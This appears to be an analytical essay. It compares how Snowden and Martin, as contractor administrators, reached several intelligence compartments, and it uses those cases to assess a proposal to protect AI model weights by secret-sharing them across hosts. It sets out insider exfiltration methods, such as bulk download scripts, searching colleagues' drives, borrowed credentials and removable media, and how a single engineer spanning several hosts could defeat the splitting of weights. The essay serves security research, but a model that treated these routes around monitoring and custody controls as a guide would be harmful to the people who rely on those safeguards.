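# Contractor system administrators who bridged compartmentalized intelligence systems, and what their cases predict for engineers serving several AI hosts

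## How separated systems come to share administrators

Intelligence agencies keep their secrets on separate computer systems and give each employee access to only some of them, which limits what one disloyal or careless person can expose. System administrators are hard to restrict in this way because they need more access than ordinary users to install, configure and maintain the computers, and one administrator may look after several systems, at the same time or one after another. Some administrators work for private contractors rather than for the agencies, as Edward Snowden did at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), called his disclosures the largest public release of classified information in the history of US intelligence.

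A proposal for protecting AI models raises the same problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under the proposal, the owner splits the weights among several hosts, which are companies or facilities that run computers holding other people's data, so that no single host has anything usable. The owner has to assume that the hosts will not combine their pieces. But data-center engineers with security clearances are scarce, and if several hosts hire from the same small pool, one engineer may work for more than one of them. That engineer could then gain access to several pieces without any host having agreed to share its own.

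### Compartments and need to know

The US government classifies information by the harm its release would do. *United States of America v. Harold T. Martin III* (2017), the indictment of another contractor, describes three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage".

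Agencies divide classified material by subject as well as by level, because with levels alone, anyone with a Top Secret clearance could read every Top Secret document. Each subject category, called a compartment, is open only to people the government has specifically approved for it, whatever their clearance level. Much of this material is formally called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). An official approved for intercepted communications may not be approved for satellite reconnaissance, although both are Top Secret.

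Need to know narrows access further by limiting a cleared person to the information their duties require, inside a compartment as well as outside. The Grand Jury for the District of Maryland described a system in which a reader must have a favorable ruling on eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement, a clearance and a need to know. An agency can settle the first three conditions once and review them every few years, but need to know depends on the person's current work, so somebody has to judge it again whenever that work changes.

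It is fairly easy to judge what an analyst needs to know, because an analyst's duties concern a subject, such as one country's missile program. An administrator maintains machines and doesn't need to understand the reports on a server to keep it running, but it is hard to do that work without being able to open them.

### What privileged access allows

An administrator's additional access is called privileged access. The NSA defined it as a higher level of access than normal processes and system operations need, according to an August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *privileged user*, describes someone who is authorized, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users are not authorized to perform. Trust matters here because a computer enforces a compartment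 by checking each request against a list of permitted readers, and whoever maintains that list can generally add their own name to it.

Routine maintenance also gives administrators access to data. An administrator moving files to a new server typically uses an account that can read every file it copies. Anyone who can reset a colleague's password can then log in as that colleague. Patching a server (installing a correction to its software) usually means running programs with the highest rights on that machine, which let them read most of what it stores. Snowden's job in Hawaii included moving large numbers of files between servers, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that he used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal drives.

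Agencies can limit this reach. If someone else holds the encryption keys, an administrator can copy an encrypted file but not read it. Two-person control, a rule that a sensitive action needs two authorized people acting together, prevents an administrator from taking such an action alone. Both measures still depend on trusted people, since somebody administers the keys, and two people can agree to break a rule or fail to watch each other. But because an administrator's power depends on how the system is designed, it would be wrong to assume that every administrator can read everything on every machine.

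### NSANet, JWICS and the case for sharing

NSANet, the NSA's internal network, is one of two networks that recur in the American cases. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) records the NSA's distinction between "core NSANet" and its enclaves, which are groups of devices that stand alone, have no outside connection, or sit behind a firewall or similar barrier. An agency can therefore separate its secrets within its own network as well as by keeping other agencies out.

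The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, manages the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which carries Top Secret and compartmented material between agencies. According to MeriTalk, a trade news site, the network began in the 1990s as a video link between DIA headquarters and the Pentagon, and has since grown to hundreds of thousands of users. DIA's deputy director, Suzanne White, explained part of the growth in the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. She said JWICS had started as the core network for military intelligence, but people had come to use it as "the daily system", and some preferred to stay on it rather than switch back and forth to SIPRNet, a military network for less sensitive secrets. Such convenience tends to bring more material and more people onto one network.

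Policy moved in the same direction after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks, partly blamed the failure to prevent them on agencies not sharing information. For instance, the NSA had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but it did not distribute the information and nobody asked for it. The commission objected that the need-to-know principle assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted to replace it with a "need-to-share" culture, in which each agency would keep its own databases but let people in other agencies search them.

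To guard against spies, the commission proposed that agencies separate reports from the sources and methods behind them, control access to the data rather than to the whole network, and keep an audit trail of queries. These are sensible protections against a curious or disloyal reader, but they are weaker against system administrators, who may be able to copy the underlying files without making a query. As an agency connects more of its systems with those of other agencies, its security depends more on this small group.

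### Clearing a contractor

Contractors can get a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* explains. Investigators then check the applicant's background, and the sponsoring agency generally decides whether the applicant is eligible, a step called adjudication. After that, clearance holders undergo periodic reinvestigation and, more recently, continuous monitoring.

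Repeating all this for every new assignment would be slow and expensive, so agencies practice clearance reciprocity: one agency accepts a clearance that another has already granted or checked. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, writes the rules. Under its *ICD 704*, intelligence agencies must accept one another's current investigations and eligibility decisions unless these carry conditions, deviations or waivers. Where a record carries such an exception, each agency may assess the risk itself.

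ODNI's *Reciprocity of Personnel Security Clearance and Access Determinations* (2022) covers the two moves that contractors commonly make. A contractor who changes companies but keeps the same sponsoring agency also keeps the clearance and the eligibility for SCI, and the agency only updates its records. When sponsorship passes to another agency, officials call the case a "crossover", and the existing clearance must be at least as high as the new sponsor requires. Transfers can be slow, and contractors complained to the GAO, Congress's audit office, that agencies left them without news when a case was late (*Actions Needed to Improve the Transfer of Personnel Security Clearances*).

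Under reciprocity, the second agency accepts the first agency's judgment about a person but still decides which compartments and machines that person may use. Reciprocity encourages shared staffing indirectly, because a company with a vacancy on a classified contract has good reason to prefer someone who already holds a clearance. The same people are therefore likely to circulate among agencies. The agencies' checks on them are also no longer independent, since the second agency relies on the first's judgment even if the first missed something.

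An agency checks whether a person holds a clearance by consulting Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of clearance records, which runs on JWICS. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Personnel Security Database Scattered Castles* (2020) requires agencies to enter approvals, denials, suspensions and revocations, as well as any waivers and the compartments each person can currently access. Some people are exempt for mission reasons, and others appear under pseudonyms. Agencies must send updates at least weekly and record any denial, suspension or revocation within 24 hours.

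A check of this sort shows only what the record contained that day. The NSA verified Snowden's record in 2009, for example, and did not learn of a flag that appeared in it afterward. A more important limitation for administrators is that ODNI does not list administrator accounts among the records that agencies must enter. A security officer who looks up a contractor can find the person's clearance and compartments, but should not expect the required entries to show whether that person can read an entire file server at another agency.

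### Privilege creep

Even an agency that grants access carefully may be poor at taking it back. Privilege creep is the build-up of access as a person changes tasks and nobody withdraws the old permissions. Forrester's *Dealing With The Access Hoarders In Your Organization*, written for security managers in ordinary companies, describes employees who gain access with each new role, department or special project and usually never give it up. This is unsurprising, since employees complain quickly when a missing permission stops their work but have no reason to complain about an extra one.

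A hypothetical contractor, Ruth Keller, joins one agency's help desk and receives the right to reset passwords. A year later she moves to the storage team, which gives her permission to copy any folder on its servers. A second agency then borrows her for a six-week file migration and gives her an administrator account on one of its servers. When the migration ends, she returns to the first agency, where she now replaces printers. Each grant was reasonable when a manager approved it, and no manager has done anything improper since, but Keller can still reset passwords and copy folders at the first agency and administer a server at the second.

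Keller's position is an example of overlapping access, in which one person holds privileged access to two or more systems that are meant to be separate. Privilege creep is one cause. Two agencies may also knowingly give the same contractor current duties at both, or buy support from one company that assigns the same staff to each. Removing stale permissions would end the overlap in her case but not in the other two.

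### Splitting a secret into shares

The proposal for AI models starts from secret sharing, in which the owner of a secret splits it into pieces, called shares, so that anyone with too few of them learns nothing about it. For example, suppose the secret is the number 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, as a clock does with 12.

To split the secret number 7 among three hosts, its owner draws two numbers at random between 0 and 10, say 9 and 5, and then picks a third so that the sum leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The third number has to be 4, because 9 + 5 + 4 = 18. Each host receives one number. To recover the secret, someone adds all three and takes the remainder after dividing by 11.

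Now suppose a thief obtains the 9 and the 5. They add up to 14, which leaves 3, and the thief still has to guess the missing share. Every guess leads to a different secret:

| Missing share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All eleven possible secrets appear exactly once, and every possible missing share is equally likely. The thief's chance of guessing the secret is therefore still one in eleven, as it was before the theft. The same is true if the thief steals the 9 and the 4, or the 5 and the 4. More computing power does not help, because the two shares do not contain the answer. The guarantee requires the owner to draw fresh random numbers for each secret.

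The threshold is the number of shares needed to rebuild the secret. Here it is all three, which protects against theft, but losing one share destroys the secret. The owner could lower the threshold to two by making 7 the starting point of a sequence that rises by a random step. If the step is 3, the next values modulo 11 are 10, 2 and 5, and each host gets one of them. Any two hosts can combine their values to work out the step and count back to 7, but one value alone reveals nothing about the secret, because with an unknown step every starting point remains possible. With a threshold of two, the owner can still recover the secret after losing one host, but a thief needs only two shares instead of three.

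A model's weights are numbers, and their owner can split each one in this way, using a much larger modulus. The hosts can also compute with the weights without reassembling them. If each host in the first example doubles its share, the results modulo 11 are 7, 10 and 8. Their sum, 25, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, as does twice the secret. Harder operations require the hosts to exchange messages, but in principle each can keep its share private throughout.

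The mathematical guarantee covers anyone who has fewer shares than the threshold. Hiring, account permissions and physical security determine whether someone can get enough shares to reach it. The proposal's non-collusion assumption is that no person or group does. A single engineer who can read the memory of enough hosts breaks this assumption as completely as a conspiracy between companies would. In the first example, an engineer with privileged access at all three hosts could recover the secret by adding 9, 5 and 4.

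Compartmented networks and split weights therefore both depend on separate custodians, and both fail if one person can reach enough of the systems, though how many is enough differs a good deal. A compartment holds readable documents, so an administrator can steal something from the first one they enter and more from each one after that. With split weights, an engineer has nothing of value until they hold enough shares to meet the threshold, at which point they have the whole model. A case in which an administrator emptied a single system is thus weak evidence against splitting weights across hosts, however much was lost. Direct evidence comes from cases in which one person held privileged access on several systems that were supposed to be separate, and investigators can explain how that happened.

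## Edward Snowden at the NSA, 2009 to 2013

Edward Snowden worked on the computers of two intelligence agencies, the CIA and the NSA, and took documents from two networks, NSANet and JWICS. As far as the public record shows, he never held administrator rights at both agencies at once. He reached other agencies' documents from inside the NSA, over networks that the agencies use to share information.

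The fullest public account is the review that the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence finished in September 2016 and published that December with many passages blacked out. To avoid disturbing a prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or anyone else whom the Justice Department considered a possible witness at his trial. Instead of speaking to his NSA colleagues and supervisors, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those people, so the material on his personality and opinions is third-hand. The dates and methods are better supported, because the NSA supplied a timeline and a forensic reconstruction. But Snowden has not stood trial, so no court has tested the timeline or the reconstruction.

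### His jobs and the access each one added

Snowden's first job with a clearance was at the reception desk of a language-research center at the University of Maryland, which sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance in February 2005. He worked there for four months. He already had the clearance when BAE Systems, a defense contractor, hired him to work on a CIA contract.

| Dates | Employer | Work | What it let him reach |
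|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | BAE Systems | System administrator for the CIA around Washington | The CIA's network in the capital region |
| 2006–2009 | CIA | Technical support officer, partly in Geneva | Classified communications systems at an overseas post |
| 2009–2010 | Perot Systems, which Dell bought in 2009 | System administrator for the NSA in Japan | NSA systems, and work on connecting them to the CIA's |
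| 2010–2011 | Dell | Technical sales role on a CIA contract | No classified CIA information |
| 2012–2013 | Dell | System administrator for the NSA in Hawaii | File servers, colleagues' drives and other agencies' web pages |
| 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton | Analyst for the NSA in Hawaii | More NSA documents, including intercepted messages |

Court records support the outline. In 2019 the government sued Snowden for publishing a memoir without submitting it for review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2019) lists three secrecy agreements that he signed with the CIA and three with the NSA. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019) gives the same dates for them. In that case, Snowden did not dispute that the agreements were enforceable. He signed the last CIA agreement on April 16, 2009, the day he resigned from the agency,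 and signed another with the NSA on May 6, less than three weeks later.

According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, when Snowden was a CIA employee, his overseas supervisor considered him energetic and experienced with Microsoft systems but poor at taking advice. The supervisor recorded six counseling sessions between October 2007 and April 2008. In September 2008 Snowden asked to leave his post early. The CIA refused, but he flew home for medical appointments anyway, and his supervisors recommended that he not return.

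The committee also wrote that Snowden had tampered with the agency's performance-review software. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, disputed this in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He wrote that Snowden had found a security hole in a CIA personnel page and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission, changing how his evaluation looked on the screen but not its content. The committee's own detail that Snowden manipulated the font fits Gellman's account fairly well.

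In Japan, Snowden came closest to working between the NSA and the CIA. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a critical review that quotes the memoir often, places him at an NSA technical center on Yokota Air Base near Tokyo. As a contractor, he maintained the local NSA systems there and helped connect them to the CIA's. Nothing in the review suggests that he had an administrator account on the CIA's systems, so it shows that he helped connect the two agencies' systems but not that he could use both.

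Snowden also noticed that the CIA in Geneva encrypted its hard drives and locked them in a safe every night, while the NSA, he wrote, "hardly bothered to encrypt anything". If that is accurate, encryption did little to limit what the NSA's administrators could read.

### The flag that reached the database too late

The CIA had doubts about Snowden, but it did not flag his clearance record until after the NSA had approved his access. Perot Systems sponsored him for NSA work on March 25, 2009, while he was still a CIA employee in good standing. On March 31 the NSA checked his record in Scattered Castles, the shared database of clearances, and found nothing against him. It approved his access on April 7, and he resigned from the CIA on April 16. On April 20 the CIA's security office added the flag, whose content the committee blacked out.

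The NSA checked three weeks before the warning existed. The database was supposed to alert agencies when a warning was added, but the NSA did not learn of this one. The committee noted that the alerting function had since been fixed, and later directed the intelligence agencies to list such warnings as close to real time as possible.

It isn't clear how much the flag should have mattered. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known. Emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a page-by-page critique on a national-security blog, says the CIA's report did not seem very serious, but the CIA took it seriously enough to act on it the following year.

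In September 2010 Snowden returned from Japan, and Dell tried to move him to a position supporting the CIA's computers. The CIA saw the flag and refused to give him access to its information. Dell put him on leave for three months until it found a job that needed no clearance, and from December 2010 he worked in technical sales on one of Dell's CIA contracts. Gellman wrote that, despite the refusal, Snowden regularly met the chiefs and deputy chiefs of the CIA's technical branches to discuss their computing needs.

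The CIA had now turned away a Dell employee whom the NSA had trusted as an administrator. The published review does not mention anyone telling the NSA. A contractor has little commercial reason to volunteer such news, and the CIA may have assumed that its entry in the shared database was sufficient notice.

The government had another opportunity to examine Snowden's background when his routine reinvestigation came due in the fall of 2010, about when the CIA refused him. U.S. Information Services, a company that ran background checks for the government, finished the reinvestigation in May 2011 and reported nothing derogatory. After the disclosures, the National Counterintelligence Executive, a federal office that reviews security failures, examined the file and called the work incomplete. The investigators had not tried to verify his employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there.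 They had not checked his own report of a past security violation, and their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend.

Calling a person's last supervisors is an obvious step in a background check, and Snowden's had complaints about him. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence thought that further inquiry into his CIA employment and the violation could have alerted the NSA.

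Snowden took leave from August 2011 to January 2012, then accepted a post as an administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, still with Dell. He had to take a polygraph test before the move. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second. By the end of March 2012 he had access to classified NSA systems again, eighteen months after the CIA had declined to give him access to its systems.

### Three ways of collecting documents

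In Hawaii, Snowden worked in an underground building called the Kunia tunnel. He ran servers that used SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, and his job included moving large numbers of files among them. In June 2012 he installed a patch on a group of servers that supported several NSA sites. The servers crashed, cutting those sites off from the network.

A manager complained by email about the untested patch. Snowden replied to everyone, copied an executive several levels up, and received a reprimand. A few weeks later, on July 12, he began what the committee called the unauthorized mass downloading of information. He collected documents in three ways, none of which required advanced computer skills.

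The first was bulk copying. The NSA had put two downloading programs, wget and DownThemAll!, on its classified networks so that administrators could fetch many files over slow or unreliable connections. Snowden gave the programs lists of web addresses and wrote short scripts to collect pages that were numbered in order. According to the committee, he copied everything he could from the NSA's internal networks and the classified web pages of other intelligence agencies, rather than selecting material about surveillance or privacy.

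He then used his administrator privileges to search his colleagues' personal network drives, each employee's storage space on shared servers. He copied whatever interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched those for files on hiring and promotion. The NSA knows how many drives he searched, but the committee blacked out the figure.

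Snowden's third route, according to the committee, was to ask several colleagues for their security credentials and use them to obtain information that they could open and he could not. Reuters had reported in November 2013 that he might have persuaded as many as 25 people to give him their credentials. Snowden denied it in an online question session two months later. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, he said he "never stole any passwords" and had not tricked "an army of co-workers", and his memoir does not address the accusation.

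Snowden's denial leaves open the possibility that he asked several colleagues for their passwords and received them, since that would involve neither theft nor an army of colleagues. The committee also reported, citing an NSA memorandum to Congress, that one of the colleagues lost his clearance and resigned. The memorandum is better evidence than a colleague's third-hand remark, so it seems likely that at least one person shared credentials with Snowden, but the figure of 25 is much less certain.

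An administrator can come across restricted material during routine work. In *Permanent record*, Snowden (2019) describes a report on the NSA's surveillance after the attacks of 2001 that belonged to a compartment he was not approved for. An official had left a draft on a system with weaker protection. Software that searched the system for labels that should not appear there found the draft and alerted Snowden so that he could remove it. He had to open it first to check that the alert was correct, and he read it to the end. He also observed that if such a restricted report leaked, anyone with access to it would be easy to identify, unless that person was an administrator. He places the discovery in the memoir's account of Japan, but in a later interview he dated it to 2012 in Hawaii.

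The story has only Snowden's word behind it, though nothing about it is technically surprising.

The dispute over whether Snowden was a whistleblower does not change any of these routes. The committee said he was not, because he took no concerns about surveillance to the officials or congressional committees authorized to hear them. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he did.

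### Why no alarm sounded

The NSA's systems for detecting unusual network traffic sent no alert about Snowden's copying, because his job was to transfer large amounts of data between servers and a few more large transfers looked normal. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence noted in a footnote that he was authorized to move large quantities of data on the network but not to take data off it for disclosure, a difference that a program measuring volume cannot detect.

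Snowden at first stored the documents on his own network drive. At some point in 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that the drive was using much more space than most employees' drives and asked Snowden what he was doing. Snowden replied that he was downloading system patches, which was part of his job. The committee does not report that anyone looked at the files.

The colleague asked the right question and got a plausible answer from someone who knew the work. Demanding to see the files would have meant accusing a peer on thin evidence. The exchange is an example of how informal oversight among administrators can fail even when someone is paying attention.

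Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. From late August 2012, he had a workstation at his desk that let him copy them to removable media without setting off the alert he expected from the NSA's network. Such workstations were common at NSA Hawaii at the time, so he didn't need special approval for his. There was no evidence that the NSA knew of this weakness.

### Heartbeat

Snowden's memoir gives a different explanation of how he came to hold so many documents. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, he began by reading what he called readboards, where each NSA site posted its news, and saving whatever interested him. When someone complained that he had exceeded his storage quota, he proposed sharing his collection with the rest of the office, which he called "the perfect cover" for gathering more. The complaint may be the same incident as the colleague's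 question, though neither source connects them.

His supervisor approved an automated version. The program, which Snowden named Heartbeat, continually searched for new documents on NSANet, JWICS, and the networks of the CIA and the FBI. It copied each document in full so that NSA Hawaii would still have the information if the cable to headquarters failed. Snowden wrote that nearly everything he later gave to journalists came through Heartbeat.

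If he is right, much of the copying took place under an official project, which does not necessarily contradict the committee. A program that collects documents from many sites needs something like the downloading tools the committee described, and in 2019 Snowden acknowledged that he had written some. Emptywheel notes that he has described the July 2012 downloads as part of transferring documents for work. The committee blacked out two passages right after describing the tools, so readers of the published version cannot tell whether the committee knew about Heartbeat.

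Both accounts could therefore describe the same activity, one by its approval and the other by its purpose. The public evidence for Heartbeat comes mainly from Snowden, who benefits if readers think his employer authorized the collection. But his admission that he wanted a cover does not help him, which makes the story somewhat easier to believe.

Heartbeat would have given one administrator the full text of documents from several agencies, even though he had an administrator account only at the NSA. The other agencies only had to let NSA Hawaii read their pages, which the 9/11 Commission's push for sharing encouraged. Even if such a program shows readers only what they are cleared to see, the person who runs it can generally access everything it stores. The other agencies had no say in choosing that person, and the CIA had refused to let Snowden see its information less than two years before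 he arrived in Hawaii.

### A new employer and the old desk

From the summer of 2012 Snowden also looked for a job as an NSA employee. That September he took and passed a test for the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. According to the committee, he had found the test and its answers among the documents he had copied. The committee's source was an NSA deputy director quoted in *Vanity Fair*. Gellman doubted the claim about the answers, since the test was for beginners and Snowden had years of experience. The unit offered Snowden about $70,000 a year, and he declined because he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000.

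In late March 2013 he moved to Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that also employed Harold Martin. His job was to analyze foreign networks and hackers for the center that defends US military networks, and it gave him access to more NSA documents. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he took the job because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked around the world. He also obtained about 22,000 reports containing some 160,000 intercepted emails and messages, and gave them to Gellman.

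Snowden could read this material at his new desk but could not remove it from there, because the workstation was a different kind. So he went back after hours to his old workstation, in another NSA building a twenty-minute drive away. The committee found that his new job gave him no reason to go there except to remove documents.

Snowden had changed employers, duties and buildings, but could still enter his former workplace and use the equipment. This was a simple form of privilege creep, and it happened within weeks rather than years. His new job gave him access to more documents, and he could still use his old desk to take documents out. The published review does not establish whether he kept his administrator rights after joining Booz Allen, or which account he used at the old desk.

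On May 15 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. The leave ended on Friday, May 31. Booz Allen began looking for him the following Monday and reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first of his disclosures. Snowden had begun the mass downloading almost eleven months earlier.

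### How many documents he took

The often-repeated figure of 1.5 million documents comes from the intelligence agencies and is not firm. In its review, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote both that Snowden removed "more than" 1.5 million documents and that the agencies assessed the number at "nearly" 1.5 million. *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), the committee's press release accompanying the review, describes the number as an estimate.

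Gellman argued that the agencies were only guessing. He quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said officials "assume that he took" every document Snowden could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, had said his agency could count only what Snowden touched and what he may have downloaded. On this view, the total mixes documents Snowden opened, documents he copied within the network, and documents he carried out of the building.

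Gellman was responding in September 2016 to a short summary, before the full review appeared, and he had received some of the documents himself. His objection still holds. The full review covers Snowden's methods at length, but its published text does not explain how the agencies separated what he copied from what he removed. They cannot examine the memory cards and drives he took with him.

According to a footnote, the total of 1.5 million documents excludes 374,000 blank ones that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Emptywheel took this to mean that a fifth of what he took was blank, which is true only if the blanks are added to the 1.5 million. Nobody choosing documents one at a time would collect 374,000 blank ones, so they are strong evidence of automated copying. They also show that the copying extended to a system belonging to another part of the government.

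By August 2016 news organizations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the official estimate, or fewer than about 1,500 documents. The number Snowden took lies somewhere between that and the estimate. Even if he left many of the documents behind, the estimate helps show how far one administrator could reach, because it approximates what he could access on the two networks.

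### What the critics changed

Most of Gellman's other complaints concern the committee's portrait of Snowden as a habitual liar. The committee wrote that he left Army training with shin splints rather than broken legs, and that he never earned a high-school equivalency diploma. Gellman had seen Army papers recording stress fractures in both shins and a state record of the diploma with its number and date. Three months later the full review repeated both claims. The committee had relied on an NSA security official for its claim about the injury, though, as emptywheel pointed out, it could have asked the Army. On the diploma, it added a footnote acknowledging that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen proof.

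Snowden said the full House intelligence report accidentally exonerated him, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016).

These are errors, or at least poor research, and they give good reason to distrust the committee's judgments of Snowden's character, but less reason to distrust its account of his access. Gellman and emptywheel did not show that the NSA's dates were wrong, or that Snowden had not searched other people's drives. Emptywheel accepted the story of the old desk, saying it answered a question the writer had wondered about. Snowden's book supports the committee on the main technical point, that he used his position as an administrator to gather documents from several agencies.

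### The controls that might have stopped him

The committee named three fairly simple measures that it thought would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected malicious use of downloading tools such as wget, physically disabled removable media on the workstations of people who did not need it for their work, and required two-person control whenever someone transferred data to removable media. Two-person control was among the reforms the NSA began after the disclosures.

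This judgment was made in hindsight, and some of the measures are more convincing than others. Detection would have been difficult because administrators had a legitimate use for the tools. If Heartbeat existed as Snowden describes it, he could have answered an alert by pointing to his supervisor's approval, much as he answered the colleague who asked about his storage.

Disabling removable media looks stronger because it does not depend on anyone interpreting what an administrator is doing. Snowden could still have read and collected the documents, but taking them home would have been much harder. The weak point is the exception for people who need removable media for their work, because administrators are among the staff most likely to qualify.

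Two-person control would have required Snowden to find a partner for every transfer. He would probably have struggled to do that for months, though much depends on how closely the partner looked. His colleagues had accepted the explanation about patches, and at least one appears to have lost his clearance after sharing credentials. A partner who checked only whether Snowden was allowed to move files would have had no reason to object, because he was.

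All three measures would also have left Snowden free to gather other agencies' documents in one place, because two apply only when data leaves the network and the third is meant to detect suspicious tools. When he joined Booz Allen, the NSA could have withdrawn his access to his old building and the workstation there. The committee did not include this simpler step, which is relevant to his last weeks in Hawaii, among its examples.

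## Harold Martin and two decades of contract assignments

Harold Martin, a contractor from Glen Burnie, Maryland, took classified documents home from work for nearly twenty years before anyone stopped him. He worked at the NSA for Booz Allen Hamilton, as Snowden did, but he gave nothing to journalists, and prosecutors never accused him of passing anything to anyone else. He worked for many companies and agencies, and he kept what he had taken when he changed jobs.

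Martin pleaded guilty, so the court record is firmer than in Snowden's case. In the plea agreement, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), he admitted one count of willfully retaining national defense information and signed a statement of facts that both sides agreed the government could have proved at trial. Between December 1993 and August 2016, he worked for at least seven private companies, which assigned him to parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. His thefts began in the late 1990s. In July 2019, federal judge Richard Bennett sentenced him to nine years in prison, one year less than the maximum.

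When the FBI searched Martin's home and car on August 27, 2016, agents took six bankers' boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) put the digital material at "conservatively, fifty terabytes". That figure, the best known in the case, is the volume seized, and prosecutors gave it before officials had reviewed the material to find out what was classified. Even some of the paper was marked "Unclassified/For Official Use Only". News reports, including CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info*, often treat all 50 terabytes as classified.

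The figure of 500 million pages in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* is also an estimate. In a footnote, prosecutors equated a gigabyte with about 10,000 pages, and 50,000 gigabytes at that rate make 500 million. *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* (Tucker and Kunzelman, 2019) reports that by the time of the sentencing, the US attorney, Robert Hur, was saying that the government had revised the 50 terabytes "significantly downward", but the article gives no new figure.

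### Twenty documents from four agencies

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Indictment* (2017) lists twenty classified documents, one for each count. The documents came from the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command (which defends and attacks computer networks for the military), and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites).

| Agency | Documents | Dates | Subjects |
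|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 13 | Eight from 1996 to 2014, five undated | Briefings, targets, a user's guide to a collection tool, the design of a communications system |
| Cyber Command | 5 | One from 2007, four from May to August 2016 | Military capabilities, gaps, targets and operations |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 1 | August 2007 | A satellite launch and an unacknowledged ground station |
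| CIA | 1 | 2008 | Sources and methods of foreign intelligence |

Some accounts miscount the documents. Ellingsen (2017), in *Harold Thomas Martin III's Indictment and Arraignment*, attributed twelve to the NSA, which would make nineteen in all. Her own list contains thirteen NSA documents, but two reports from 2014 share an entry.

Although Martin pleaded guilty to only one count, the agreed statement of facts covers all twenty documents, so the spread across four agencies is established. The proportions from each agency are less informative, because prosecutors chose these twenty from a much larger quantity, presumably based on what they could prove and describe in public. The proportions in the full set could be quite different.

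An agency's name on a document does not show that Martin worked there. He could have obtained the CIA document over a shared network, as Snowden did with other agencies' pages, without having an account at the CIA.

### What his jobs were

The court filings do not support describing Martin as an administrator of many agencies' systems, as lists of rogue insiders sometimes do. Prosecutors wrote that he worked on "highly classified, specialized projects" and had access to government computer systems, programs and information, which could describe an administrator, a programmer or an analyst. The plea agreement raised his recommended sentence partly because he had used a "special skill" to commit and conceal the offense, but it does not name the skill. He certainly knew computers, since he had taken government courses on encryption and secure communications and was studying for a doctorate in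 information security management when the FBI arrested him.

Martin joined Booz Allen in 2009, according to *NSA suspect is a hoarder. But a leaker?*, a New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He worked at the NSA from 2012 to 2015, according to CyberScoop. *NSA Contractor Who Hoarded Secrets at Home Is Sentenced to Nine Years*, a Times article carried by Pulse Uganda, reports that part of this work was for Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. When he was arrested, he was working for the Pentagon's acquisition office in Alexandria, Virginia. His Pentagon contract also included secret cyber projects at Fort Meade, where the NSA and Cyber Command have their headquarters, according to a CNN report carried by GantNews.

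None of these reports calls Martin a system administrator. The public record contains almost nothing about his work before 2009, since the filings name neither his employers then nor the agencies they sent him to.

Larger claims about Martin's access come from weaker sources. *A New Spy Scandal Exposes the Corruption of Privatized Intelligence*, published in The Nation, cites an unnamed former Pentagon official who said his access went far beyond Snowden's. Martin made a similar boast in a letter that investigators found among his files, signed "Hal" and apparently written in 2007 to government employees he worked with. He called them "clowns", said he had seen nearly all their computer-security secrets, and warned that "they" were already inside the perimeter. He added that he would not expose his colleagues if they did nothing to harm his future.

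Prosecutors did not say whether he ever sent the letter. They used it to argue that he resented his colleagues and was too dangerous to release. It is better evidence for that argument than for what he could access. Someone who had known him well told the Times that he occasionally embellished his achievements.

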